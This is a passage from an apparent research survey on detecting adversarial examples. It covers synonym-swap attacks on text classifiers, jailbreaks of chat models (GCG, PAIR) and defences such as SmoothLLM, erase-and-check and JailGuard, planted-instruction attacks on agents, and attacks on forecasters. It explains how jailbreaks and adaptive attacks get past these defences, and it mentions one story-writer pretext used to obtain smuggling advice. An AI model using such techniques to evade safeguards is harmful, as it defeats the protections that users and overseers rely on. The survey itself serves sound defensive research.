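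They attacked it with probability weighted word saliency (PWWS). For each word, PWWS looks up synonyms in WordNet, a database that groups words by meaning, and picks the one that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then makes the swaps in order, starting with the words that most affect the classifier's output and whose replacements lower that probability the most. In this review, it changed "smart" to "impertinent" and "sweet" to "odoriferous". The classifier then labelled the review negative, with a probability of 56.3%.

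Both new words are rare, and this turned out to be typical. On IMDb, a collection of long film reviews, the substitutes that PWWS chose were on average about twelve times rarer in the training data than the words they replaced. Mozes and colleagues' detector, frequency-guided word substitution (FGWS), reverses this. It takes every word whose log frequency in the training data is below a threshold δ and replaces it with its most frequent synonym, if that synonym is more common. With X for the original text, X′ for the new one and y for the label that the classifier gives to X, it raises an alarm if

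f(X)_y − f(X′)_y > γ.

In the example, "impertinent" becomes "smart" again and "odoriferous" becomes "sweet". The probability of "negative" falls from 0.563 to about 0.001, which gives a score of 0.562. Mozes and colleagues chose γ so that the detector flagged at most 10% of clean validation texts. They tuned δ on adversarial examples from a simple attack.

The same procedure can also cause false alarms on clean reviews. In one, FGWS changed "wholeheartedly" to "disagree" in the phrase "i wholeheartedly recommend this dvd". Together with several other swaps, this reduced the probability of "positive" from 99.4% to just under 50%. In another, FGWS changed the name of the skateboarder Tony Hawk to "kevin pitch". FGWS also misses attacks that use ordinary words. Changing "old" to "ancient" in a lukewarm review of a horror film was enough to flip the label, and FGWS found nothing to replace.

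On IMDb, FGWS detected 76.4% of adversarial examples from PWWS and 81.5% of those from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters sentences and keeps the most promising ones. DISP detected 66.2% and 70.4%, respectively. Both methods had a false positive rate of about 9%. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, FGWS detected fewer of each, 65.6% and 57.0%, with a false positive rate of 11.4%.

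### Voting over random rewrites

Wang, Xiong and He (2021), in *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples through Randomized Substitution and Vote*, did not assume that the attacker's words are rare. They reasoned that the word swaps in an adversarial text depend on each other, so replacing words at random should disrupt their combined effect. In a preliminary test on news articles with 40% of the words masked, the classifier still labeled over 90% of clean texts correctly and recovered the correct label for about half of the adversarial ones.

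The RS&V detector makes 25 copies of the text. In each copy, it replaces 60% or 80% of the words, depending on the dataset, with random synonyms, leaving very common words alone. It adds up the classifier's raw scores for each label over the copies and flags the text if the label with the highest total differs from the label of the original text. It gives flagged text the new label, which makes it a purification method too.

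The copies read badly. In one, a security flaw that "puts users at risk" became one that "blue users at risk". This doesn't matter as long as most copies keep the label. A single bad synonym, like "disagree" in the FGWS example, has much less influence on a vote over 25 copies.

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and detection rate, allows a comparison with the earlier detectors. These figures are averages over five attacks on a BERT classifier:

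| Dataset | DISP | FGWS | RS&V |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | 78.9% | 87.1% | 92.1% |
| IMDb (film reviews) | 79.6% | 91.8% | 96.5% |
| Yahoo! Answers (question topics) | 76.0% | 88.8% | 93.0% |

RS&V changed the classifier's accuracy on clean texts by less than one percentage point on all three datasets.

### Removing one word at a time

Mosca and colleagues replace each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, and measure how firmly the classifier keeps its label. If y* is the label for the full text and f gives the raw class scores, the word-level differential reaction (WDR) of word xᵢ is

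WDR(xᵢ) = f(x without xᵢ)_{y*} − max over y ≠ y* of f(x without xᵢ)_y.

A negative WDR means that the label changes when the word is removed. In one of the paper's examples, a review calls a film "the worst trash". Without "worst", the score for "negative" is 1.68 and the score for "positive" is −1.75, so WDR is 3.43 and the review is still labeled negative. An attack changed "worst" to "tough" and "sick" to "silly", which made the classifier label the review positive. Removing either of the attacker's two words is enough to reveal the attack. Without "tough", for example, "positive" scores −1.50 and "negative" scores 2.14, so WDR is −3.64.

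The detector sorts the values for all the words and passes them to a small set of decision trees, trained on 1,500 clean and 1,500 adversarial texts. Mosca and colleagues trained it on PWWS examples from IMDb, then applied it to other attacks, datasets and classifiers without retraining. WDR's F1 score on IMDb was 92.1%, against 89.5% for FGWS. The gap was much larger for BAE, an attack that uses BERT to find words that fit the context. WDR scored 88.0% and FGWS 65.6%. Words that fit the context are often common, which weakens the rarity signal FGWS relies on.

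WDR did worst on Rotten Tomatoes, a set of short film reviews, where its F1 score on PWWS examples was 74.1%, compared with 78.9% for FGWS. In a short text, a single genuine word can decide the label, so removing it can look like removing an attacker's word. The method is also slow because it runs the classifier once per word, or about 160 times for a typical IMDb review.

### A common benchmark, and a test that changes nothing

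These comparisons used different attacks and texts, so *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Yoo, Jang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a benchmark of ready-made adversarial texts covering four datasets, four classifiers and four attacks. Generating 5,000 such texts takes up to 44 hours. The attacks are PWWS, BAE, TextFooler and TF-adj. TextFooler replaces the most influential words with close neighbours in a space of word meanings, and TF-adj is a version of TextFooler with much stricter similarity requirements.

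Yoo and colleagues also proposed a detector, robust density estimation (RDE), that does not transform the text at all. It takes the classifier's internal features z, compresses them to 100 numbers and fits a bell-shaped distribution to the training texts of each class y:

p(z | y) ∝ exp(−½ (z − μ_y)ᵀ Σ_y⁻¹ (z − μ_y)),

where μ_y is the centre of the class and Σ_y describes its spread. A text is suspicious if its density under the predicted class is low. Outliers among the training texts would distort μ_y and Σ_y, so RDE estimates both from the most tightly clustered part of the data. It needs no adversarial examples and only one run of the classifier, but it does need access to the classifier's internals.

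RDE had the highest ROC-AUC in 29 of 30 combinations of dataset, attack and classifier. So at least against static attacks, a defender who could see inside the classifier did better than FGWS and didn't need to change any words.

The transformation approach has since caught up. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *RTD-Guard*, used ELECTRA, a public language model whose training task was to spot words that another model had replaced. RTD-Guard masks the five word pieces that ELECTRA finds most suspicious and computes

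S = (f(x)_c − f(x_masked)_c)²,

where c is the label for the unmasked text. The default threshold of 0.09 corresponds to a change in probability of 0.3. This needs two queries to the classifier and no access to its internals. On IMDb, with a BERT classifier and 10% false positives, Zhu and colleagues measured these detection rates:

| Detector | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE | TF-adj |
|---|---|---|---|---|
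| Perplexity (how unlikely the text is under the language model GPT-2) | 43.9% | 33.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% |
| FGWS | 84.6% | 88.2% | 62.1% | 72.6% |
| RDE | 96.6% | 88.2% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| WDR | 97.6% | 92.5% | 95.9% | 98.2% |
| RTD-Guard | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.0% | 96.3% |

RTD-Guard checked 2,444 news texts in 35 seconds, compared with 64 for RDE, 78 for FGWS and 384 for WDR. It needs a version of ELECTRA for the text's language, and Zhu and colleagues tested it only on English.

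They also left out SST-2, the benchmark's hardest dataset. With BERT as the classifier, RDE detected only 48% to 66% of adversarial examples there, depending on the attack, and FGWS detected 35% to 80%. SST-2 sentences have a median length of 16 words, against 161 for IMDb. In *RedHerring Attack*, Rusert (2025) found a similar pattern when retesting two of the older detectors on equal numbers of clean texts and PWWS examples, where random guessing would be 50% accurate. WDR was 92% to 94% accurate on AG News but only 56% to 77% on Rotten Tomatoes. FGWS was more accurate on Rotten Tomatoes, at 82% to 84%.

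The false positive rate of 10% is a bigger problem, because nearly all alarms would be false if attacks were rare. Yoo and colleagues hoped later work would adopt a stricter standard, but RTD-Guard's main results still use 10%.

The benchmark also leaves out attacks that failed to change the label. When Yoo and colleagues included them, RDE's results got much worse for BAE and TF-adj, two attacks that often fail. Some of the failed attempts were almost identical to clean texts, so it is debatable whether a detector should flag them.

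### Whether the swaps keep the meaning

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) reports that a large share of the replacement words produced by four common substitution methods are ungrammatical or change the meaning. Attacks that use WordNet ignore the sense in which the text uses a word, so they can replace "sweet" with "odoriferous" even when "sweet" doesn't describe a smell. In *BERT is Robust!* (2021), human judges tended to disagree that the new word preserved the meaning, for every attack tested.

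Earlier studies had often reached more favorable conclusions, partly because of the question they asked people. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (2020) argues against asking whether two texts are "similar", since people may say yes whenever only a few words differ. It recommends asking directly whether the changes preserve the meaning.

Attacks succeed far less often when this condition is strict. In Yoo and colleagues' benchmark, TextFooler reduced BERT's accuracy on IMDb from 91.9% to 0.6%, while TF-adj, which has stricter similarity requirements, reduced it only to 84.2%. Most of TextFooler's successes therefore seem to depend on swaps that a careful reader would not accept. If a swap reverses the meaning of a review, the classifier's new label may be correct, in which case the text is not an adversarial example.

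Defenses that swap synonyms have the same problem with clean texts. *Double Perturbation* (2021) had people judge the sentiment of sentences before and after synonym swaps selected by its attack. They gave the same answer for 85% of the original sentences. Because the swaps were not random, the figure is not a direct estimate of the false positive rate for FGWS or RS&V, but it shows that a synonym swap can correctly change the label. Masking a word avoids introducing a false meaning, but it can still remove the one word that carried the sentiment.

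### Attackers who know about the detector

Few of these detectors have been tested against an adaptive attacker. Mosca and colleagues left such tests to future work, and Zhu and colleagues assumed an attacker who queries only the classifier. Wang and colleagues ran such a test on AG News, with a small convolutional network as the classifier. The table gives the share of attacked texts that received the right label, first when the attacker ignored the detector and then when the attacker could query the detector and classifier together. The GA and PSO attacks use population-based search, and the HLA attack uses only the predicted label.

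| Attack | FGWS, static | FGWS, adaptive | RS&V, static | RS&V, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 76.2% | 48.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% |
| PWWS | 75.8% | 45.4% | 85.1% | 81.4% |
| PSO | 76.2% | 42.7% | 86.8% | 84.8% |
| TextFooler | 77.5% | 50.7% | 86.0% | 85.0% |
| HLA | 80.0% | 50.9% | 88.1% | 89.4% |

FGWS lost most of its benefit. Wang and colleagues suggested that this was because attackers kept to common words. Mozes and colleagues had found that attacks were much less successful when restricted to substitutes as frequent as the original words, but evidently attackers can often succeed despite this restriction.

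RS&V's figures look excellent, perhaps too good. The HLA attack did slightly worse with access to the detector than without it, even though an attacker with access could have reused the examples made without it. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it could also mean that the attack's search got stuck. Wang and colleagues thought that the randomness kept the attacks from finding good replacements. Researchers made the same argument for randomised image defences, which often failed once attackers averaged over the random choices. Wang and colleagues don't describe an attack that averages over more than the 25 votes already built into RS&V.

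Yoo and colleagues tested RDE against an attacker who keeps swapping words after the label has changed, until the wrong label has a probability above 0.9. With TextFooler and a RoBERTa classifier, RDE's ROC-AUC on IMDb fell from 0.986 to 0.929, while FGWS's rose from 0.880 to 0.905, probably because the extra swaps added more rare words. An attack that pushed the text still further into the wrong class evaded RDE, but its texts had more grammatical errors and differed more in meaning from the originals.

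An attacker may also try to cause false alarms, because a moderator who keeps seeing them on correctly labelled posts may stop trusting the detector or switch it off. Rusert studied texts altered so that the classifier still labels them correctly but the detector flags them. Across four datasets, these alterations reduced detection accuracy on texts that should have passed by an average of 62 percentage points for FGWS, 39 for WDR, and 39 for UAPAD, which adds a fixed perturbation to every input and checks whether the label changes. A false positive rate measured on ordinary texts therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate under this kind of attack.

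Rusert proposes ignoring the alarm when the classifier is confident. On AG News, with a cutoff of about 0.9, this raised the accuracy of FGWS on the altered texts from 34.9% to 82.6% and lowered its detection of PWWS examples from 96.8% to 88.9%. But PWWS stops as soon as the label changes, which usually leaves the classifier unsure. Yoo and colleagues' stronger attacker continues until the wrong label has a probability above 0.9, and a detector that ignores alarms when the classifier is that confident would miss those texts.

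## Language-model prompts: altering a request and comparing the answers (2023 to 2026)

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that makes a model comply anyway. The attacker is usually the user, so there is no other human reader to deceive. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) that the text an attacker adds can be longer than the request. The limit ε on the size of a change, already awkward for text classifiers, therefore loses most of its meaning.

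A chat model also has no fixed set of labels to compare. The defender can classify each answer as a compliance or a refusal, as the earliest defences did, or measure how far the answers differ in meaning.

### Why strings found by search are brittle

The best-known automated jailbreak, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), appends a gibberish-looking string to a harmful request. It uses the model's gradients to search for a string that makes the model likely to begin its answer by agreeing. *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) reports that this search takes about 256,000 queries per string by default.

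The search scores only the exact string, so it doesn't favor strings that would still work after a typing error. A language model also processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so changing one character can replace a token with several unrelated ones. Robey and colleagues tested strings that GCG had found for two openly available chat models, Vicuna and Llama 2. Unaltered, the strings worked 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Randomly changing 5% of the characters was usually enough to halve the success rate, and changing 10% could reduce it to below 1%.

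### SmoothLLM: a vote over edited copies

SmoothLLM makes N copies of the prompt and changes q% of the characters in each. It edits the whole prompt, so it doesn't need to know where an attacker's string begins. The model answers every copy, and a function JB scores each answer 1 if it is a jailbreak and 0 if it is not. The verdict is

V = 1 if (1/N) Σⱼ JB(LLM(Qⱼ)) > γ, and V = 0 otherwise,

where Qⱼ is the j-th copy and γ is normally 1/2. SmoothLLM then returns a randomly chosen answer that agrees with V.

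Suppose a jailbreak still works on two of ten copies. The average is 0.2, so V = 0 and the user gets one of the eight harmless answers. If the jailbreak has an independent 20% chance of working on each copy, the attack succeeds only 0.6% of the time, because it must work on at least six of the ten copies. If the chance is 60% per copy, the attack succeeds 63% of the time, so the vote no longer helps.

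Robey and colleagues proved a guarantee for attacks that always fail once k or more characters of the string have changed. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, found that the success of real attacks declines gradually as more characters change. Their fitted curves for GCG on Llama 2 give a success rate of about 2% after changes to ten scattered characters and 10% after a change to ten consecutive characters. That 10% could mean that every string still works after one edit in ten, in which case the vote stops nearly all of them, or that one string in ten still works after almost every edit, in which case the vote lets that string through.

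The vote cut GCG's success rate to below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2 when it used more than six copies with randomly replaced characters. With only two copies and 10% of characters replaced, the rate still fell to 13.9% on Vicuna and 3.1% on Llama 2, because the attack has to work on both copies.

The defence needs N model calls instead of one, and it makes ordinary answers worse because the model is answering a damaged prompt. On PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, using 20 copies with 5% of characters changed lowered Llama 2's accuracy from 76.7% to 70.3%. With heavier editing, models sometimes replied that the question was a series of unrelated words, which several common versions of JB wrongly count as a jailbreak.

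To recover the lost accuracy, Robey and colleagues tried returning the answer to the unedited prompt whenever the vote found no jailbreak. This restored performance on an instruction-following test, and they report similar robustness. The robustness is puzzling, because the rule as they describe it would also return the harmful answer to an attacked prompt whose edited copies failed to jailbreak the model.

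### Dropping tokens at random

*Defending Against Alignment-Breaking Attacks via Robustly Aligned LLM* (Cao, Cao and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using the altered copies only to decide whether to release the original answer. If the model does not refuse the original prompt, the method makes 20 copies of it and drops a random 30% of the tokens from each. It rejects the request if the model refuses more than 20% of the copies (at least five). It recognises refusals by openings such as "I'm sorry", so the model only has to write about ten tokens per copy.

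The threshold is needed because deleting words can make a harmless prompt unintelligible. "Do you like apples?" can become "Do you apples?", and the model may reply that it can't answer. If 5% of the shortened copies of a harmless prompt drew such replies, rejecting the prompt after one of them would turn away 64% of such prompts. Requiring five would reduce that to 0.3%.

On Vicuna, the method cut GCG's success from 98.7% to 10.7%, while the share of harmless questions answered fell only from 99.3% to 98.7%. On Guanaco, another open model, that share fell from 95.3% to 92.0%. The method also cut the success of popular handwritten jailbreaks, which typically set up a role-play, from 82% to 8% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, with no loss on harmless questions. The low threshold probably helps here, since a majority vote over 20 copies would need ten failures to stop an attack.

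Cao and colleagues report that the check added less than 20% to the normal running time, but they measured this on 150 attacks. The check stops as soon as it has counted enough refusals. It has to run all 20 copies of a harmless prompt, so harmless prompts should take longer.

### Erase-and-check and its guarantee

Erase-and-check, a method from Kumar and colleagues, uses a separate safety filter that labels text harmful or safe, and does not use the chat model's answers. It deletes the last token of the prompt, then the last two, and so on up to the last d. It runs the filter on the full prompt and every shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter labels any of them harmful.

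Suppose the filter would flag the harmful request P, and an attacker appends a string α of at most d tokens to disguise it. Once the method has deleted as many tokens as α contains, exactly P remains, and the filter flags it. The content of α makes no difference, so

detection rate on P + α ≥ detection rate on P, for every α of up to d tokens.

Tramèr's robust classifier also searches the inputs around the one it receives, which is infeasible for images. For prompts, the search is short if the attacker only appends text, because the original request remains intact.

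Kumar and colleagues could find the guaranteed detection rate by running the filter on plain harmful requests alone. The rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter, and 100% on 120 test requests with DistilBERT, a much smaller language model that they trained for the task. At d = 20, the Llama 2 version wrongly flagged about 3% of safe prompts and the DistilBERT version about 2%.

The number of checks depends on where the attacker may add text. For a prompt of 100 tokens and d = 20, appended strings require 21 checks. A block inserted anywhere requires about 1,800, and this number grows roughly as n·d for a prompt of n tokens. Tokens scattered through the prompt require more than 10²⁰, and this number grows as n^d. Even with DistilBERT, checking for scattered tokens took 0.32 seconds per prompt when d was 2 and 28 seconds when d was 6. A faster version for appended strings checks a random 30%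 of the shortened prompts. It caught over 90% of GCG attacks in under 0.03 seconds, but it offers no guarantee.

The guarantee also covers only added tokens. If the attacker rewords the request, no deletion will bring the original back.

### Measuring divergence between free-text answers

Counting refusals misses attacks that don't change whether the model refuses. In a hijacking attack, someone plants instructions in the text that a model is processing, such as a line in a scam message that makes a spam checker answer "Not spam". If an edit breaks the attack, the checker answers "Spam", so neither answer is a refusal.

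Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *JailGuard*, therefore compared the answers themselves. JailGuard makes eight altered versions of the prompt and turns the model's answer to each into a vector, by averaging vectors that represent the meanings of its words. The similarity Sᵢⱼ of two answers is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way. Dividing each answer's similarities by their sum gives a profile of how it relates to all the answers,

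Qᵢ(k) = Sᵢₖ / Σₘ Sᵢₘ.

The divergence Dᵢⱼ between answers i and j is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of Qᵢ from Qⱼ, a measure that MagNet's consistency test also uses. JailGuard flags the prompt if any Dᵢⱼ reaches 0.02. It also flags the prompt if all the answers are refusals, since those would agree with one another and their divergences could stay below the threshold.

If two of three answers are identical and the third has a similarity of 0.5 to both, the profiles are (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) for the identical answers and (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) for the third. The largest divergence is 0.22, well above the threshold. If the third answer's similarity to the others is 0.9, the largest divergence is only 0.005. A single answer that differs enough therefore raises an alarm, whereas in SmoothLLM's majority vote the other two would outvote it.

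Zhang and colleagues tested JailGuard on GPT-3.5 with 4,000 successful attacks of twelve kinds and 6,000 ordinary prompts. The table shows results for several transformations used alone and for the default mixture of punctuation, targeted insertion and translation. The false positive rates are calculated from the reported detection rates and precision.

| Transformation | Detection rate | False positive rate |
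|---|---|---|
| Inserting punctuation | 65.7% | 8.1% |
| Deleting characters | 75.4% | 12.9% |
| Inserting a mask marker, mostly in sentences with often-repeated words | 79.2% | 11.6% |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 79.3% | 27.5% |
| Translating into another language and back | 83.4% | 20.7% |
| Default mixture | 86.1% | 13.8% |

When Zhang and colleagues kept the default mixture but replaced the divergence, which compares the answers' meanings, with a SmoothLLM-style vote on refusals, detection fell from 86.1% to 41.8%.

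These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Zhang and colleagues chose the threshold and the mixture using 70% of the same data, including attacks. Even if the figures are accurate, the false positive rate is too high for filtering ordinary traffic. If one prompt in 10,000 were an attack, JailGuard would raise about 1,600 false alarms for each attack it caught. Each check uses eight model calls, which cost about one cent at GPT-3.5's prices and take one to two seconds when run in parallel.

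### Disagreement without an attack

Many harmless prompts have no single right answer, which can lead to false alarms. A model asked to "Suggest some names for a friendly group in telegram" produces different names every time, so JailGuard raises an alarm. Answers to factual questions can also diverge. When Zhang and colleagues asked whether Antarctica is at the North or South Pole, most answers were nearly identical, but a few worded the same fact differently enough to bring the divergence to 0.11.

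More copies cause more false alarms, because JailGuard uses the largest divergence between any two answers. Eight answers form 28 pairs, and 32 form 496. Going from 2 copies to 32 raised detection from 66% to 100% in a smaller test, but overall accuracy peaked at 6 to 14 copies and then fell as false alarms increased.

Some of the disagreement would occur even without the edits. Chat models usually pick each token at random from the likely candidates, and a setting called temperature controls how much their choices vary. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to four small chat models, repeating each request five times at each temperature. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of the requests, depending on the model, got different verdicts (refused, partly answered or answered) across the five repeats. At temperature 0, where a model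 always picks the most likely token, the figure was still 5% to 12%. Larsen attributes the variation at temperature 0 to tiny numerical differences in the hardware and to mistakes by the model that judged the answers.

A defender can lower the temperature for the test and set the threshold using benign prompts run under the same conditions. That would keep false alarms at a chosen rate, but a noisier model would need a higher threshold, so the test would miss more attacks.

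### Images given to chat models

Many chat models also accept images, so attackers can use the faint pixel changes that work on image classifiers or write instructions into the picture. For images, JailGuard rotates or blurs the picture or reduces its number of colour levels, much as feature squeezing does, and compares the model's text answers. On the open model MiniGPT-4, it caught 88.3% of 400 attacks. Its precision of 74% implies that it also flagged about 21% of 600 ordinary inputs.

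*VALD* (Kadvil, Fares and Tal, 2026) reduces the computation such a test needs by running a simpler test first. It aims to detect attacks that make a model describe an image wrongly. VALD makes ten altered copies of the image and compares the model's image encoder's numerical representations of them with its representation of the original. It sets the threshold on clean images so that 95% of them pass and get one ordinary caption. If an image fails, the model captions all eleven versions, and VALD applies JailGuard's divergence to the captions. A clean image therefore needs 1.5 captions on average instead of 11.

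If the captions also diverge, a larger language model combines them into one, keeping what most captions mention. A false alarm therefore requires extra computation, but the user still gets an answer.

*MirrorCheck* (2024) compares images instead of captions. It captions the input image, generates a new image from the caption, and measures how similar the two images are. It uses several encoders to measure similarity because an attacker may have built the adversarial image to fool one of them.

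### Prompts that persuade by their meaning

Altering the prompt works best when an attack depends on its exact wording. PAIR, another automated jailbreak, has one language model rewrite a request repeatedly until the target model complies. The resulting prompt is ordinary prose that works because of its meaning. SmoothLLM cut PAIR's success rate by a factor of 29 on GPT-3.5 but only halved it on Vicuna and GPT-4. Kumarappan and Mehrotra likewise found that PAIR prompts withstand more character changes than GCG strings do.

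*Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) argues that character edits protect only moderately against such prompts and degrade ordinary answers too much. It proposes transformations that preserve meaning instead. These degrade answers to harmless prompts less, but a faithful paraphrase of a persuasive prompt should be persuasive too. All the versions then get the same harmful answer, so a consistency score does not detect the attack.

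JailGuard missed one such prompt, which asked on behalf of a story writer how a character might carry valuables across a border without arousing suspicion. GPT-3.5 treated it as a harmless question. The prompt also got past SmoothLLM and Self-reminder, a defence that instructs the model not to produce harmful content. A transformation strong enough to remove the persuasive framing would also change what harmless prompts ask. Synonyms and translation, the two transformations in the table that rewrite the most, already produced the most false alarms.

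Attackers can also adapt to the defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defences against jailbreaks and planted instructions, and adaptive attacks bypassed most of them more than 90% of the time. Robey and colleagues and Cao and colleagues had each reported that adaptive attacks on their own defences did no better than ordinary ones. But one of Cao and colleagues' adaptive attacks never converged, so its failure is weak evidence for the defence.

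### The role of these tests in 2026

*SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of systems that screen prompts and answers, recommends judging them by the attacks they miss, the delay they add and the harmless prompts they block. Tests that alter the prompt do poorly on delay because they run the model several times. *Single-pass Detection of Jailbreaking Input in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM with a separate judge model needs about ten runs. The paper's own detector needs one. On Llama 2, it caught 99.75% of GCG attacks and wrongly flagged 0.25% of ordinary instructions, but on Vicuna it flagged 12.5% of ordinary instructions and caught only 79% of PAIR attacks.

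*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (2026) reports that many researchers had turned by 2026 to detectors that read the model's internal state. It finds these detectors accurate in ordinary tests, but those that inspect one fixed layer are brittle against adaptive attackers. Recent work tends to use consistency as one part of a larger system, as VALD does. In *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models*, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) feed a small classifier several measurements of how an image matches a set of general text prompts, one of which is stability under weak transformations.

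Researchers have also applied the idea to agents, which are language models that act by calling tools such as email or a file system. *MELON* (2025) looks for instructions planted in the material an agent reads. It runs the agent a second time with the user's task replaced by a neutral one that normally needs no tools. If the agent tries to forward a file in both runs, the user's task can't be the reason for the second attempt, so the instruction probably came from the material. MELON therefore raises an alarm when the agent attempts the same action in both runs.

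## Attacks on forecasting models, and what changes when the output is a series of numbers (2020 to 2026)

A forecasting model predicts the future values of a series, such as hourly electricity demand, from its past values. An attacker who can alter the past values, for example by tampering with a meter or the network that carries its readings, can make the forecast wrong. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) describes this danger for a virtual power plant, which trades electricity on behalf of many small producers and consumers. False meter readings bias the plant's forecasts and can lead to wrong market decisions. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* (2025) states that researchers have studied attacks on forecasters less than attacks on models that classify series, and proposes a detector that compares forecasts made from shortened inputs.

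### Windows, horizons and error measures

The model takes the last L values of the series, called the window, and predicts the next H, called the horizon:

(vₙ, …, vₙ₊L₋₁) → forecasts of (vₙ₊L, …, vₙ₊L₊H₋₁).

The input and the forecast are often 96 readings each, so with hourly data the model predicts four days from the previous four. When a new reading arrives, the window moves forward one step and the model makes a new forecast.

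Write y for the true future values and ŷ for the forecast. The mean absolute error (MAE) and the mean squared error (MSE) are

MAE = (1/H) Σ |ŷₕ − yₕ| and MSE = (1/H) Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)².

The root mean squared error (RMSE) is the square root of the MSE, which puts it back in the units of the series. R² compares the squared errors with those of a forecast that always equals the average ȳ of the true values:

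R² = 1 − Σ (ŷₕ − yₕ)² / Σ (yₕ − ȳ)².

It is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one no better than the average, and it can be negative.

Suppose the true values are 10, 12, 14 and 16, and the forecast is 11, 12, 13 and 17. The MAE and the MSE are both 0.75, and R² is 0.85. If the last forecast is 20 instead of 17, the MAE doubles to 1.5, but the MSE rises sixfold to 4.5 and R² falls to 0.1. The choice of measure therefore affects how strong an attack looks, even between the RMSE and the MSE, because an attack that doubles the RMSE quadruples the MSE.

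Most forecasting models learn from earlier parts of the series they will predict. Time-series foundation models, such as TimeGPT and Google's TimesFM, learn from large collections of other series and can forecast a new one without further training. LLMTime writes the past values as text and has a general language model such as GPT-4 continue the sequence. Time-LLM converts the series into a representation that a language model can process.

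### Image attacks applied to series

An attack on a forecaster replaces the wrong label with a large error. An untargeted attacker looks for the perturbation δ that maximises

L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where L is an error measure such as the MSE. A targeted attacker minimises L(f(x + δ), t) for a chosen series t. The attacker doesn't know the true future y either, and can use the model's forecast from the unaltered window in its place.

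*Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning for Multivariate Time Series Regression* (Mode and Hoque, 2020) applied FGSM and BIM to three kinds of neural network. The networks predicted a household's power use from seven measurements over the previous 14 hours, and Google's share price from the previous 60 days. FGSM raised the RMSE by 11% to 20% on both tasks. BIM raised it by 22% to 26% on power use and by 27% to 35% on the share price. These increases are modest given that the attacks could change each normalised reading by up to 0.2, more than six times the usual limit of 8/255 for images.

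At particular times, the errors were larger than the averages. In one hour, a forecast of 2.10 kilowatts fell to 1.36 under FGSM and 0.37 under BIM. In another, a forecast of 4.51 kilowatts rose to 5.24 under FGSM and 6.94 under BIM. An electricity supplier using these forecasts might generate too little in the first hour and too much in the second.

Many of the examples transferred between networks. In the share price forecasts, FGSM examples made for one network raised the error of the other two by 16.9% and 16.2%, more than FGSM examples made directly for those two (12.9% and 13.1%). Athalye and colleagues listed black-box attacks outperforming white-box ones among the warning signs for image defences, so the direct attacks were probably weaker than they could have been.

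*Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to forecasting and adds a term that compares the frequencies present in the series. The attack's target was a series 10% above the true future values. With the PatchTST forecaster on weather data, the mean absolute error between forecast and target was 0.216 without an attack, 0.125 with PGD and 0.086 with the new method. Because the target was close to the true values, the attack may have made the forecasts more accurate. The experiment therefore shows how well an attacker can steer a forecast, but it is weaker evidence of how much harm the attack does. A real attacker would also have to build the target without knowing the future values.

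### Forecasts that are probability distributions

In *Adversarial Attacks on Probabilistic Autoregressive Forecasting Models*, Dang-Nhu, Singh and colleagues (2020) attacked models that output a probability distribution for each future value. Such a model computes a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for the next value, draws a random value from that distribution, and uses it as input for the next step. Repeating the whole process gives many possible futures, and averaging over them estimates the quantity χ the user wants, such as the expected share price in ten days.

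The attacker chooses a target t for that quantity and minimises

‖δ‖ + c · φ(E[χ(y)], t),

where φ measures distance and c sets the balance between a small perturbation and a close match. The randomness makes the gradient hard to compute. Dang-Nhu and colleagues therefore wrote each random draw as μ + ησ, with the random number η independent of the input. Each simulated future then changes smoothly with the input, and the attacker can average the gradients over many of them. This worked better than a more general estimator whose results varied too much from run to run, and it produced successful attacks with small perturbations on stock trading and electricity consumption. Like expectation over transformation, the method copes with randomness by averaging over it, so random sampling inside a forecaster gives little protection.

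An attacker could target a quantity χ other than the mean, such as the spread of the forecast, which a trader may use to judge risk. A detector that compares only mean forecasts could miss a change in the spread.

### Attacks on foundation models

TimeGPT and the largest language models are available only through queries. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting*, therefore estimated the perturbation's direction from how the forecast responded to a small random change. They tried to push the forecast toward random noise with the same mean and spread as the input. The models predicted 48 values from the previous 96, and the perturbation was limited to 2% of the dataset's mean. As a control, they tested random noise of the same strength. The table gives some of their results as MSE. iTransformer and TimesNet are smaller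 models trained on the series being forecast.

| Model and series | Clean | Random noise | Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMTime with GPT-4, Istanbul traffic | 0.805 | 0.883 | 1.417 |
| LLMTime with GPT-4, electricity transformer | 0.071 | 0.076 | 0.083 |
| TimeGPT, exchange rates | 0.256 | 0.329 | 0.578 |
| TimeGPT, electricity transformer | 0.059 | 0.059 | 0.060 |
| Time-LLM, electricity transformer | 0.089 | 0.102 | 0.099 |
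| iTransformer, exchange rates | 0.034 | 0.044 | 0.049 |
| TimesNet, exchange rates | 0.056 | 0.065 | 0.062 |

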